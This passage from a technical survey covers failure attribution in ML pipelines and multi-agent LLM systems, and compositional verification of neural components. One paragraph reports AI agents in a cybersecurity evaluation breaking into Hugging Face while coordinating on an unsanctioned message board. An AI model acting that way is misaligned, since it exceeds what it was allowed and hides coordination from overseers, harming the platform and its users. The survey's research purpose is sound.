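In one such image, a teddy bear was wearing glasses, and the detector had wrongly included "computer" in its list. Workers corrected the list by removing the word, but the new caption was worse. The language model gave a teddy bear with glasses such a low probability that it wrote about a person instead, a weakness that the detector's mistake had hidden. Nushi and colleagues call it a non-monotonic error when correcting one component makes the output worse in this way.

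The same thing may have happened more widely with words for activities. Correcting only the objects in the detector's lists raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 69.1%, but correcting only the activities lowered it to 57.1%. Given a correct activity, the language model sometimes produced phrases such as "a woman holding an office". The 0.7-point fall is too small to prove much, though the individual examples are clear.

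Substitution tests can miss a faulty component when error is non-monotonic. If correcting the detector's output makes the caption worse, the test does not attribute the failure to the detector, even though its output was wrong. An engineer who relied only on this result would leave the detector's fault in place, and it could cause failures after someone improved the language model.

### Attribution without correct answers

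Making repairs by hand is slow, and often nobody has correct outputs for the intermediate stages. Chowdhury and D'Souza designed SETA to work without those outputs. It uses metamorphic relations, which are rules about how a component's output should behave when its input changes. For example, adding light fog to a photograph should not make a detector report new objects. An engineer can check this without knowing which objects are in the photograph.

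Chowdhury and D'Souza applied SETA to their railway example, in which one object detector feeds five classifiers. They added simulated fog, snow, blur and other disturbances to railway images, then ran the system on the original and altered versions. For each run they recorded an execution trace, a log of which components ran and their inputs and outputs.

Under the detector's relations, every object it found in the altered image had to be among those it found in the original, with the same label and in nearly the same place. A classifier had to give the same label both times. SETA gives each component a failure contribution score, which is the share of system failures in which that component broke a relation. It then scales the scores so that they add up to 1.

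Only two classifiers ran during the experiment. The detector had the highest score for each of ten kinds of disturbance. In fog, for example, it scored 0.45, against 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier. The sizes of these scores are hard to interpret because scaled scores should add up to 1 for each disturbance, but the published ones add up to about 0.10 for one type of noise and 1.05 for changes in brightness. The ranking is more believable, but it depends on what SETA counts as a system failure.

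SETA counts a run as a system failure if any component breaks a relation. In symbols, let Zᵢ be 1 if component i breaks a relation and 0 if it does not. Whenever Zᵢ is 1, the run is a system failure by definition. The failure contribution score is therefore

P(Zᵢ = 1 | system failure) = P(Zᵢ = 1) / P(system failure).

The denominator is the same for every component, so the score ranks components by how often they break their own relations. It doesn't measure whether those breaks spoiled the final result, so the definition of system failure largely determines the ranking.

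Suppose that in 1,000 runs the detector breaks a relation 100 times and the speed-sign classifier 20 times, never in the same run. SETA attributes 83% of the failures to the detector and 17% to the classifier. But if the detector's errors all concern distant poles that don't affect the train, while each of the classifier's errors produces a wrong speed limit, all of the harm comes from the component with the lower score. The definition also misses some real failures. If the detector overlooks the same sign in both the clear and foggy images, its output is consistent, so it breaks no relation.

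Another weakness of the railway detector's relations is that they allow objects to disappear. They require the objects in the altered image to be among those in the original, so a speed sign that vanishes in fog breaks none of them. When a run counts as a failure, SETA's algorithm also raises the score of any component that ran on only one version of the image. If the detector misses the sign, the speed-sign classifier does not run on the altered image, so its score rises because of the detector's mistake.

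Chowdhury and D'Souza checked SETA by using it to estimate the accuracy of three image classifiers whose real accuracy they could measure. The estimates were within two percentage points, although SETA identified the wrong classifier as the worst (the bottom two were almost tied). None of the classifiers received another's output, so this check could not show whether SETA traces errors correctly along a chain.

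A better definition would judge the final result separately from the components, for example by asking whether the train ended up with the right speed limit. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz took this approach in *Towards Accountable AI* (2018) when they returned to the captioning system. They had people judge the final captions and trained decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) to predict bad captions from the state of each component. Even then, a component that often errs when the system fails may only be passing on errors from earlier components.

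Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that SETA's scores show correlation, not cause. But the scores take little work to produce, because nobody has to write out correct answers. An engineer could use them to decide which component to examine first, then use oracle substitution to check whether repairing that component changes the final result.

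## How well can failures be attributed in chains of language-model agents?

The captioning and railway systems had fixed connections, so an engineer could list in advance which component fed which. For many teams of language-model agents, no such list can be made. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two of these teams in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator agent directs a fixed set of specialists, such as one that browses the web. Captain-Agent assembles a new team for each task. A second attempt at the same task may involve different agents in a different order, so a repair that would have saved the first attempt may not apply to the second.

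The agents also hand over free text instead of numbers or lists of objects. Free text can express doubt that a fixed format would leave out, but no simple program can check whether it contains everything the next agent needs. The logs can also be very long, with the 86 coding runs in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) averaging about 120 steps. Over that many steps, one agent may correct another's mistake, copy it, or keep repeating the same failed search. A failed run can therefore contain several mistakes, some of which didn't affect the result.

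### Which step was decisive?

Researchers usually want to learn from such a log which agent caused the failure and at which step. They define that step in two ways, which can lead to different answers. Suppose the fire agency asks a team of agents how many houses stand within two kilometres of a fire, and the correct number is 100.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Tells the searcher to find the number and the checker to compare it with the current housing register |
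| 2 | Searcher | Reads an old map and reports 40 houses |
| 3 | Analyst | Uses the 40 houses to estimate how many people must leave |
| 4 | Checker | Approves the figures without opening the register |
| 5 | Writer | Sends the agency a report based on 40 houses |

Under the more common definition, the decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, express this as a formula, which in words is

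decisive step = min { i : correcting step i makes the run succeed }.

Here that is step 2, since the later agents would have worked from the right number. The searcher is responsible.

Chen and colleagues look instead for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

decisive step = min { t : every possible continuation after step t fails }.

The team could still recover after step 2, because the checker's job was to compare the number with the register. The team lost that chance at step 4, so the checker is responsible.

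Taken literally, the second definition would often pick the last step, because a language model's output is partly random and the writer might have looked at the register by luck. Chen and colleagues avoid this by treating an error as recoverable only if a later agent has the explicit job of catching it. The answer then depends on how the developers divided up the work. If the planner had not ordered a check, the searcher's mistake would be decisive under both definitions.

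The first definition gives no answer when either of two errors would have spoiled the result on its own, as in the ridge fire, because correcting only one doesn't help. For these cases, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, choose the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one of their examples, a 15-step run, agents had to find the character missing from a program in the programming language Unlambda. A web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and a third agent made up an answer from them at step 12. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to step 12 because a language model estimated that correcting step 8 or 9 would not have been enough, but they did not rerun the agents with complete definitions.

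The two definitions lead to different repairs. In the housing example, the first leads a developer to the searcher's old map and the second to the checker's failure to check. A careful developer would fix both, but researchers who mix up the definitions will get misleading scores. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes the decisive step as the one where failure becomes "unrecoverable", yet runs its tests on Who&When, a benchmark whose labels follow the first definition. A method that picked step 4 in the housing example would be scored as wrong on that benchmark, even though step 4 fits the paper's description.

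### Scores on Who&When

Most of this work starts from Who&When, a 2025 dataset of logs from 184 failed runs of 127 agent systems. Experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The best method at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%.

Of the 184 runs, 126 are short ones from automatically assembled teams, averaging 8.7 steps. The other 58 are long ones from hand-built systems such as Magentic-One, averaging 51.6 steps. Random guessing finds the right step in 12.0% of the short runs and 4.2% of the long ones, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026).

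Two methods from 2026 do much better. DCFA, by Wang and colleagues, has a language model list suspicious steps, draw a graph of which steps depended on which, and propose one step as the cause of the failure. A second model then examines that step's neighbours in the graph and estimates how the final answer would change if each of them had been correct.

Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, works backwards from the step where the wrong answer appears. A model traces the information behind that answer and marks where errors entered, spread or disappeared. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat an action without progress. This produces at most four possible causes, and the model then predicts which repair would have prevented the failure.

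| Method and model | Uses the task's correct answer | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | No | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| DCFA with DeepSeek-R1-671B | Yes | 53.2% | 22.4% |
| DCFA with GPT-5 | Yes | 47.6% | 24.1% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | No | 50.0% | 32.8% |

The table shows progress since 2025, but it can't be used to rank the two methods because only DCFA had the correct answers to the tasks. The margins are also small. EMFA beat the previous best method by 3.45 percentage points on the long runs, or two runs out of 58.

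The choice of model matters about as much as the method. With three open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7), EMFA found the right step in only 25% to 29% of the long runs. DCFA ranged from 16% to 24% across six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Qwen3 models and a smaller DeepSeek-R1. Neither team tested the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

The way GPT-4o is asked also affects its accuracy. When Liao and colleagues gave it a whole log and asked for the decisive step, it found the right one in 5.2% of the long runs. In *Structural Baselines*, it did so in 17.2%. A simple program that looked for error messages, repetition and drift from the task also found the right step in 17.2% of the long runs, and it named the right agent more often than GPT-4o (65.5% against 50.0%). On the short runs, GPT-4o found the right step more than twice as often as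 the program.

Finding the agent responsible for a failure is much easier than finding the step that caused it. EMFA named the right agent in 74% of the long runs and 67% of the short ones. That may be enough to decide which agent to work on next, but a developer would still have to read much of the log to decide what to change.

### How far full logs help

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. If the searcher reports 40 houses, its output does not show whether it misread a good map or correctly read an old one. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a developer could not reliably find the cause from such logs.

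They therefore built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs with full logs. The runs come from Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single coding agent whose planning and tool use count as separate components. Each log includes the instructions and messages each component received, its output and its exchanges with tools, as well as a description of the whole system and its code. The table gives GPT-4o's results when it could look up parts of the log as needed and was given the task's correct answer or test result.

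| What GPT-4o could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system description | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| All three | 66% | 30% |
| All three, and could replay steps | 67% | 33% |

Full logs raised the rate of finding the step responsible for a failure from 17% to 30%, which Chen and colleagues report as a 76% gain. The inputs and the system description each help a little alone and much more together, perhaps because an input is hard to judge without knowing what the agent was supposed to do with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 also did relatively well, while the smaller open-weight models Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B did worse. When GPT-4o had the full log but not the correct answer, it found the step in 26% of runs. This test is closer to the situation of a developer whose agents have failed on a new problem.

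Even with full logs, early errors are hard to find. In Magentic-One's runs, the score for identifying the right step was 52% when the decisive step fell in the last third of the run, but only 8% in the first third. A bad plan at the start may look reasonable until much later, when a search based on it fails. This is a serious weakness because most of Magentic-One's decisive errors came early.

### How reliable are the labels?

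All of these scores measure agreement with labels that people chose after reading logs. In the first round of labelling for TraceElephant, the annotators' agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They then discussed and settled their differences. For *TRAJDEBUG*, three annotators labelled 486 failed runs. Their agreement on the step, on a similar scale, was 0.91 for customer-service conversations, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for the much longer coding runs.

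Experts agree less when they can mark as many steps as they like. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to the failure in each of 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 16% were marked by all three and 56% by only one. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to write code.

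In and colleagues conclude that failures often have several reasonable explanations, and that models scored badly on Who&When because it accepts only one. They scored models from 0 to 1 on how closely their ranking of steps matched the order of the experts' votes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long runs and 0.79 on short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings.

They are right that a single label can hide real ambiguity, but their results don't show that models are good at finding the decisive step. A ranking can score well by including many steps that at least one expert disliked. Some of the experts' disagreement is also about whether correcting a given step would have saved the run. That is a factual question, and answering it requires replaying the run with that step corrected, but these experts had only the logs.

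The labels in Who&When also come from expert judgement. EMFA follows the same approach, so its "counterfactual verification" is a model's opinion about what a correction would do. Chen and colleagues provide software for replaying their runs, but their annotators worked from the logs. Their attribution method uses the software to change the input at a suspect step, then runs only the next three steps. It can therefore show that the agents' behaviour improved, but not that the final result would have changed.

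In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) reviewed several methods that rerun agents from an intermediate step. They found no figures for any of these methods on how often a restored run behaved like the original when nothing was changed. If restored runs differ from the original even without changes, a better result after a correction may not be due to the correction.

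Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether runs restored from a saved state match the original, using 24 saved states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program made the decisions, so no language model added randomness. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original, and when they failed 20% of the time, 20 differed. Yet the saved states were identical, and repeated restorations of the same state agreed with each other. The saved data had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when tools failed. Once they saved that too, every restored run matched. None of the differences changed the final grade, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

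Exact replay may be impossible with a commercial model that runs on its maker's servers. A developer can instead run many continuations with and without the correction, since a single successful rerun could be luck. If 9 of 10 corrected runs succeed and 3 of 10 uncorrected ones do, the correction probably helped.

### Errors that researchers plant

Researchers can get more reliable labels by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to a chosen step, planting an error there and letting the agents continue. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the dataset includes only runs in which the planted error turned success into failure. *AgenTracer* also used replay and planted errors to label runs, then trained a small attribution model on them.

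Labels from planted errors have a better causal basis than expert opinion, but the errors can be unnaturally easy to spot. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple program on word patterns in the runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. The program scored each step separately, so it could not detect, for example, that an agent claimed to have a book it had earlier failed to find. It still picked the planted error in all 311 runs. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which read whole runs, found 56% to 59% of the planted errors.

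Planting the errors had also left a trace in the logs. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error. Two small language models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, and both scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by at most 9.

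Xu and Gao also examined AFTraj, a benchmark with 108 planted errors and 55 natural failures.

| Method | Planted errors found | Natural errors found | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-pattern program, reading one turn at a time | 66% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 55% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 55% | 61% |

The program and GPT-4.1 tie overall only because of the benchmark's mix of planted and natural failures. For failures that arise naturally, a developer would be much better off with GPT-4.1. Task type may explain part of the difference, since every coding failure in AFTraj was planted and most natural failures came from other tasks.

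High scores on planted errors are therefore weak evidence that a method will find the errors agents make on their own. *CoEvo-RSI* left the single-agent runs of *Who&When Pro* out of its tests because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". Given what Xu and Gao found, some of those high scores may come from clues left by planting the errors.

### Failures between agents

A label that names one agent at one step cannot describe a faulty interface between agents. For example, if the searcher omits the date of its map and the checker assumes that the map is current, the label can name only one of them, even though both contributed to the failure.

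Taxonomies of failure can describe such cases better. Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced the best known, MAST, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). It has 14 types of failure. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), MAST draws on more than 1,600 logs and shows that poor coordination and flaws in system design do as much harm as errors by individual models. The TraceElephant labels suggest something similar. Orchestrators and planners were responsible for 18% to 29% of failures, often because they divided the task badly or chose the wrong agent. Agents that browsed the web, edited code or otherwise acted on the outside world accounted for more than half.

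Counting types of failure does not establish what caused the failures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Cemri and colleagues often found failures of verification in successful runs too. If 30% of failed runs contained a coordination problem, better coordination might prevent far fewer than 30% of the failures. Cemri and colleagues provide more direct evidence from experiments in which they changed a system's design, which brought improvements of 9.4% and 15.6%.

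Attributing a failure to individual agents is even harder when hundreds of them act together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the case, there are data on 1,206 agents, and about 700 transcripts show the agent taking part. The transcripts therefore identify particular participants, and the message board shows that they acted as a group. It is much harder to say whether the attack depended on any one of them. The others would probably have carried on without any single agent, so the but-for test might clear all of them, as it cleared every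 voter in the 11–0 election. The test is more useful when applied to the message board, because the agents would have found it much harder to work together without it.

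## When do guarantees about parts add up to a guarantee about the whole?

A fire agency would rather know in advance that its pipeline will work than attribute a failure afterwards. Compositional verification aims to establish that the whole pipeline will work, using what each supplier has shown about its own component. The logic is sound and fairly simple, but it needs guarantees that the makers of neural networks can rarely give.

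### Contracts that fit together

The most common approach is assume-guarantee reasoning, which gives each component a contract before anyone connects the components. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) represents a contract as a pair (A, G), where A is the component's assumption and G is its guarantee. A component satisfies its contract if A implies G, so when A is false, the component satisfies the contract whatever it does.

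For a pipeline of three components, let E be the conditions in which the agency will use the system and R the requirement for the whole. The pipeline meets R if every component satisfies its contract and

E ⇒ A₁, G₁ ⇒ A₂, G₂ ⇒ A₃ and G₃ ⇒ R.

Suppose the wildfire watch must send an order to a suitable crew within 10 minutes of the first image that shows smoke. It might have these contracts, with all times counted from that image:

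| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | The image shows smoke | An alarm within 1 minute, with a picture of the smoke and a score of at least 0.5 |
| Selector | An alarm within 1 minute, with a picture of the smoke and a score of at least 0.3 | A report within 4 minutes that places the fire to within 200 metres |
| Assigner | A report within 5 minutes that places the fire to within 500 metres | An order to a suitable crew within 9 minutes |

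Whenever a fire's smoke appears in an image, the detector raises an alarm with a score of at least 0.5, which is more than the selector needs. The selector's report is earlier and more precise than the assigner needs, and the assigner's order goes out a minute before the deadline. Each component's guarantee can be stricter than the next component's assumption, but not looser. The argument does not cover a fire behind a ridge, because no image shows its smoke and E ⇒ A₁ fails.

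This argument doesn't require running the three components together. If the detector's makers release a new version that satisfies the same contract, the other two suppliers don't need to retest theirs. Wu and colleagues' improved distance model made car detection worse because no contract specified what the detector needed from it, such as accuracy at long range.

Contracts would also have exposed the problem behind the canyon fire. The detector's makers guaranteed alarms at any hour and with any score, while the selector's makers assumed alarms would come in the daytime. The guarantee does not imply the assumption, and the integrator could have seen this by comparing the two in writing.

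Software can do some of this checking. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* gives the formula for combining two contracts into one:

- combined guarantee: (A₁ ⇒ G₁) and (A₂ ⇒ G₂)
- combined assumption: (A₁ and A₂), or (A₁ and not G₁), or (A₂ and not G₂)

The last two cases in the combined assumption arise only if a component breaks its contract, so for working components the assumption is that A₁ and A₂ both hold. The software then eliminates the variables that connect the two components, such as the alarm's score. The resulting contract for the detector and selector together has only camera images and fire reports as variables.

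### Guarantees that hold most of the time

No detector catches all smoke, so a realistic guarantee comes with an error rate. Suppose that, when their assumptions hold, the detector, selector and assigner break their guarantees with probabilities of at most 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. If the pipeline fails, one of the stages must have been the first to break its guarantee, and that stage had received a good input. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

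P(pipeline fails) ≤ 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.04.

The bound holds even if the stages' errors aren't independent. If all three stages tend to fail in fog, their failures overlap, and the pipeline fails less often than the sum suggests. Shared causes do harm when one stage is supposed to catch another's mistakes, as with the false alarms in fog, but here every stage has to succeed. The bound is close to the failure rate for independent errors, which is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.0395. It becomes useless for long chains of unreliable stages, since the error rates of ten stages at 0.1 each add up to 1.

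However, each rate must hold for the inputs that the stage really receives. Suppose the selector's makers measured 0.02 on their test file, and no kind of input is more than r times as likely in use as in that file. Then

P(error in use) = Σ P_use(x) × P(error | x) ≤ r × Σ P_test(x) × P(error | x) = r × P(error in test).

If r is 10, the selector's bound grows from 0.02 to 0.2 and the pipeline's from 0.04 to 0.22. The selector's error rate can rise tenfold, as it did in the earlier fog example, where fog was ten times as common among the detector's false alarms as in the selector's test.

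If the test file has no alarms at dusk, r is infinite and the test gives no bound. An agency can estimate r for features it records, such as weather or time of day, but not for features nobody thought of.

The mix of inputs can matter a lot. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) studied TaxiNet, a neural network for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. The researchers put its error rates into a mathematical model of the taxiing aircraft and calculated the worst-case chance that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline during two stretches of 20 steps each.

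| Light in the two stretches | Worst-case chance of straying |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for the dark. These figures also depend on the aircraft starting centred and pointing straight ahead with a probability of at least 90%. When Watson and colleagues required only that it probably started near the centre, the figure for two bright stretches rose from 0.030 to 0.099. Each stretch therefore needs a contract too, since it has to leave the aircraft in a position that meets the next stretch's starting assumption.

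### A contract for a neural network

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) explains how to use assume-guarantee reasoning when one component is a neural network. Its example is a car that must stop at red lights. The network classifies a camera image, for example as red or green, and a braking system acts on the class. Slightly simplified, the requirement is that whenever the image shows a red light, the car stops within 3 seconds.

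One approach splits the system in two. The brakes and the vehicle have to guarantee that the car stops within 3 seconds whenever the network classifies the image as red. Engineers can check this with established tools, because the class is just a value in a program. The network has to guarantee the right class for the image, which is much harder to check because a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 different values.

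Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore proposed a contract that covers only some regions of the input space. An algorithm groups known inputs that lie close together and have the same correct label. Each group gives a centre c and a radius r, and the contract for that region is

|x − c| < r ⇒ Label(x) = Label(c).

Verification software then tries to prove this for every possible input in the region. A weaker contract rules out only one type of error. For example, a car can tolerate a network that sometimes mistakes a green light for yellow, but not one that mistakes red for green.

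Păsăreanu and colleagues only sketched the car example. Their proofs concerned a network for ACAS Xu, a system under development for the US Federal Aviation Administration that tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Starting from 2,662,704 inputs with known labels, they proved 177 regions safe. The network could not give any wrong advice in 125 of these regions, and it could not give certain kinds of wrong advice in the other 52.

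This showed that such contracts are possible, but the network had only five inputs, including the other aircraft's distance and speed. The contracts also don't cover inputs that fall between the regions. For those, Păsăreanu and colleagues propose a program that watches the inputs and switches to a fail-safe action. Another problem for the car is that a region's contract assumes every image close to a picture of a red light also shows a red light.

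### Proofs about systems that see

In the closed loop of a car or aircraft, a small error can grow over time. One way to handle this is a perception contract. As *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains, engineers replace the vision network with a simpler model that allows every estimate the network might produce, and usually some others. If the vehicle stays safe whichever of these estimates it receives, it will also stay safe with the real network. Researchers have used such contracts to prove that a car stays in its lane, but they can only use sample data to check whether the simpler model covers every estimate the network might produce.

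Another approach is to model the camera as well. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies a simulated car that must brake to avoid hitting a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from an image, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. A third network stands in for the camera by generating images the car might see at each distance. Akinwande and colleagues divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to determine, for each cell, whether the car was safe from every start in it.

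With greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, the calculation settled all 10,000 cells. The car was safe in 6,536 of them, and each of the other 3,464 contained at least one start from which it failed. The calculation took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor, mostly for the 3,868 cells that an earlier method had left undecided.

The proof applies only to images that the stand-in camera can generate, and these matched the simulator's images poorly, scoring 0.449 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Akinwande and colleagues also built a better stand-in for colour images, which scored 0.823, and have so far used it to settle just over 80% of the cells. They trained and tested it on simulated images, and no formal result connects it to a real camera.

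A more accurate component can also be harder to verify. In about 10 hours of computing, Akinwande and colleagues verified 120 cells for a small vision network that misjudged distances by 0.38 metres on average. For a larger network with an average error of 0.17 metres, they verified only 10.

Engineers can sometimes design a system so that its safety depends less on the learned component. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated braking system that takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera with a learned model. If the radar and the laser are both accurate to within a certain error, so is the median, whatever the camera reports. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy when the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's when there is no rain or snow. Both conditions held in 35% of the simulated situations, so Vin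 and colleagues relied on a proof for those situations and spent all their testing time on the rest.

Eight hours of testing supported a guarantee, with 99.8% confidence, that the car kept its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the whole system for the same time supported only 91.55%. For a simulated drone, the guarantee rose from 99.61% to 99.81%. The tool combined the evidence with the same additive bound as in the wildfire example and wrote the result as a safety case.

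The improvement is real, but it depends partly on assumptions. Vin and colleagues took the manufacturers' guarantees as true and assumed that the brakes would slow the car enough at least 99% of the time. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the error will not show up in the calculation.

### One error budget for several stages

An integrator can also use the additive bound to work out how reliable each stage has to be. If a three-stage pipeline is allowed to fail 10% of the time, each stage can be allowed to fail a third as often, about 3.3% of the time. Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, compared this approach with two others using conformal prediction. This technique uses a model's scores on calibration examples to set a threshold that new examples will meet with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

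Kotte's pipeline finds names in a text, links each one to a database entry and decides what type of thing it is. An example counts as covered if all three stages meet their thresholds. The simplest method sets a 90% threshold for each stage separately. Kotte's own method sets one threshold for the whole pipeline, based on the worst of the three scores for each calibration example. One threshold is enough because all three scores are below it exactly when the worst one is. Kotte calibrated each method on news text, aiming for 90% coverage.

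| Method | News | Twitter | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each stage separately at 90% | 86.5% | 64.8% | 59.0% |
| Error budget divided between stages | 93.4% | 100% | 100% |
| One threshold for the whole pipeline | 96.4% | 100% | 100% |

Separate thresholds missed the target even on news, and their coverage fell to about 53% with six simulated stages. The other two methods did well on Twitter and Wikipedia, but only because their thresholds happened to be loose. The mathematical guarantee requires new examples to come from the same source as the calibration examples.

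These results show how stages combine, but not how often the pipeline was right. Kotte calculated the scores from each model's confidence in its own prediction, without comparing the prediction to the correct answer. An example counts as covered if all three models were confident enough, even if all three were wrong. When Kotte aimed for 80% coverage, the single threshold achieved 76.6%, though with 500 test examples the shortfall could be due to chance.

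*Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (2025) develops a variant that estimates how much of the uncertainty comes from each of two stages and adjusts when the data for one stage changes. This would suit an agency whose detector is updated while its selector stays the same.

### No formula for smoke

The main obstacle is the first contract in the chain. A program can check whether a score is at least 0.5 or a report arrived within four minutes, but not whether an image shows smoke. Nobody has a formula that separates images with smoke from images without it, and if someone did, the agency could use it as the detector.

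Păsăreanu and colleagues noted in 2018 that researchers had not agreed on a formal definition of correctness for learned components. Engineers train a network on labelled examples because they can't write down the rule. The detector's guarantee therefore depends on testing it on a sample of labelled images. Even if every later step in the argument is a rigorous proof, the conclusion is no stronger than that test.

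A simulator can supply an imperfect definition. Refaeli and colleagues could prove properties of artificial fires above a certain brightness, but they could not prove that real fires look like the artificial ones.

The assigner is easier to guarantee because a program can check exactly whether a crew has had enough rest, or whether it can reach a fire by a certain time on a given map. A pipeline may therefore have strong guarantees at the end and weak ones at the start, where it takes input from the outside world.

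### Working without a definition

Engineers can require less of the network. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) left TaxiNet out of the taxiing system and calculated which estimates would keep the aircraft safe, meaning within 8 metres of the centreline and turned no more than 35 degrees from it. Their simplest model divides position and heading into three ranges each, which gives nine possible estimates.

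When the aircraft is far to the right and pointing further right, three of the nine estimates are safe because they all make the controller turn left, even though two of them are wrong about the aircraft's position or heading. When the aircraft is on the right but pointing straight ahead, six of the nine are safe. An industry partner has used these relaxed requirements to help specify what its network must do.

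However, such a requirement fits only one controller. If engineers change how the controller reacts to an estimate, they have to recalculate the requirement, and the network may no longer meet it. The method also needs a good model of everything except the network. Such a model exists for an aircraft on a taxiway, but hardly for a fire and the crews fighting it.

Another option is to watch the system while it runs. Păsăreanu and colleagues derived a monitor that follows TaxiNet's estimates and flags any sequence that might lead the aircraft into danger. Because the monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, it has to cover the worst case, so it also flags harmless sequences. In their model, the chance of at least one flag approached 1 as the journey grew longer.

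Frequent flags are tolerable if the system has a safe response. A taxiing aircraft can stop and wait. The wildfire watch could flag every alarm at dusk as outside the selector's contract, but waiting could let a fire spread, so it would have to pass these alarms to the already overloaded dispatcher.

Engineers can also accept that the first guarantee is statistical and carry its uncertainty through the rest of the calculation. Peper, Miao and colleagues did this in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) for a simulated agent that must reach a target without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. They measured how often each size of error occurred, put a margin of uncertainty around each frequency and used verification software to calculate the worst case within those margins.

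The result is safe but very cautious. The agent succeeded in all 1,000 runs of each trial in its normal environment, yet the guaranteed chance of success was only 0.69 to 0.84, depending on where it started. The guarantee also depended heavily on how finely the model divided space. In one comparison, halving the width of the grid squares raised the guarantee from 0.036 to 0.9998, though the agent had not changed. A low guarantee may therefore mean that the system is dangerous, or only that the model is crude.

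Peper and colleagues also tested whether the measured frequencies still applied in a new environment. Their confidence that the frequencies applied was 65% to 78% when nothing had changed and 0% in ten environments where the estimates had become biased. This check would help an agency that moves its detector to another region. However, the researchers left out environments with smaller changes, which they could not clearly classify, and an agency would need the check most in those environments.

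### Fair parts and an unfair whole

The properties discussed so far, such as the accuracy of a report, can be passed along the chain from one component to the next. Fairness is a well-studied example of a property that cannot be passed along this way. Under one common definition, a system is fair if people who are similar in the ways that matter for a task have similar chances of a good outcome.

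*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that two systems can each be fair in this sense but produce unfair results together. Its main example is a website with space for one advertisement. An employer and a shop each decide whether to bid for a visitor's attention, and if both bid, the shop wins.

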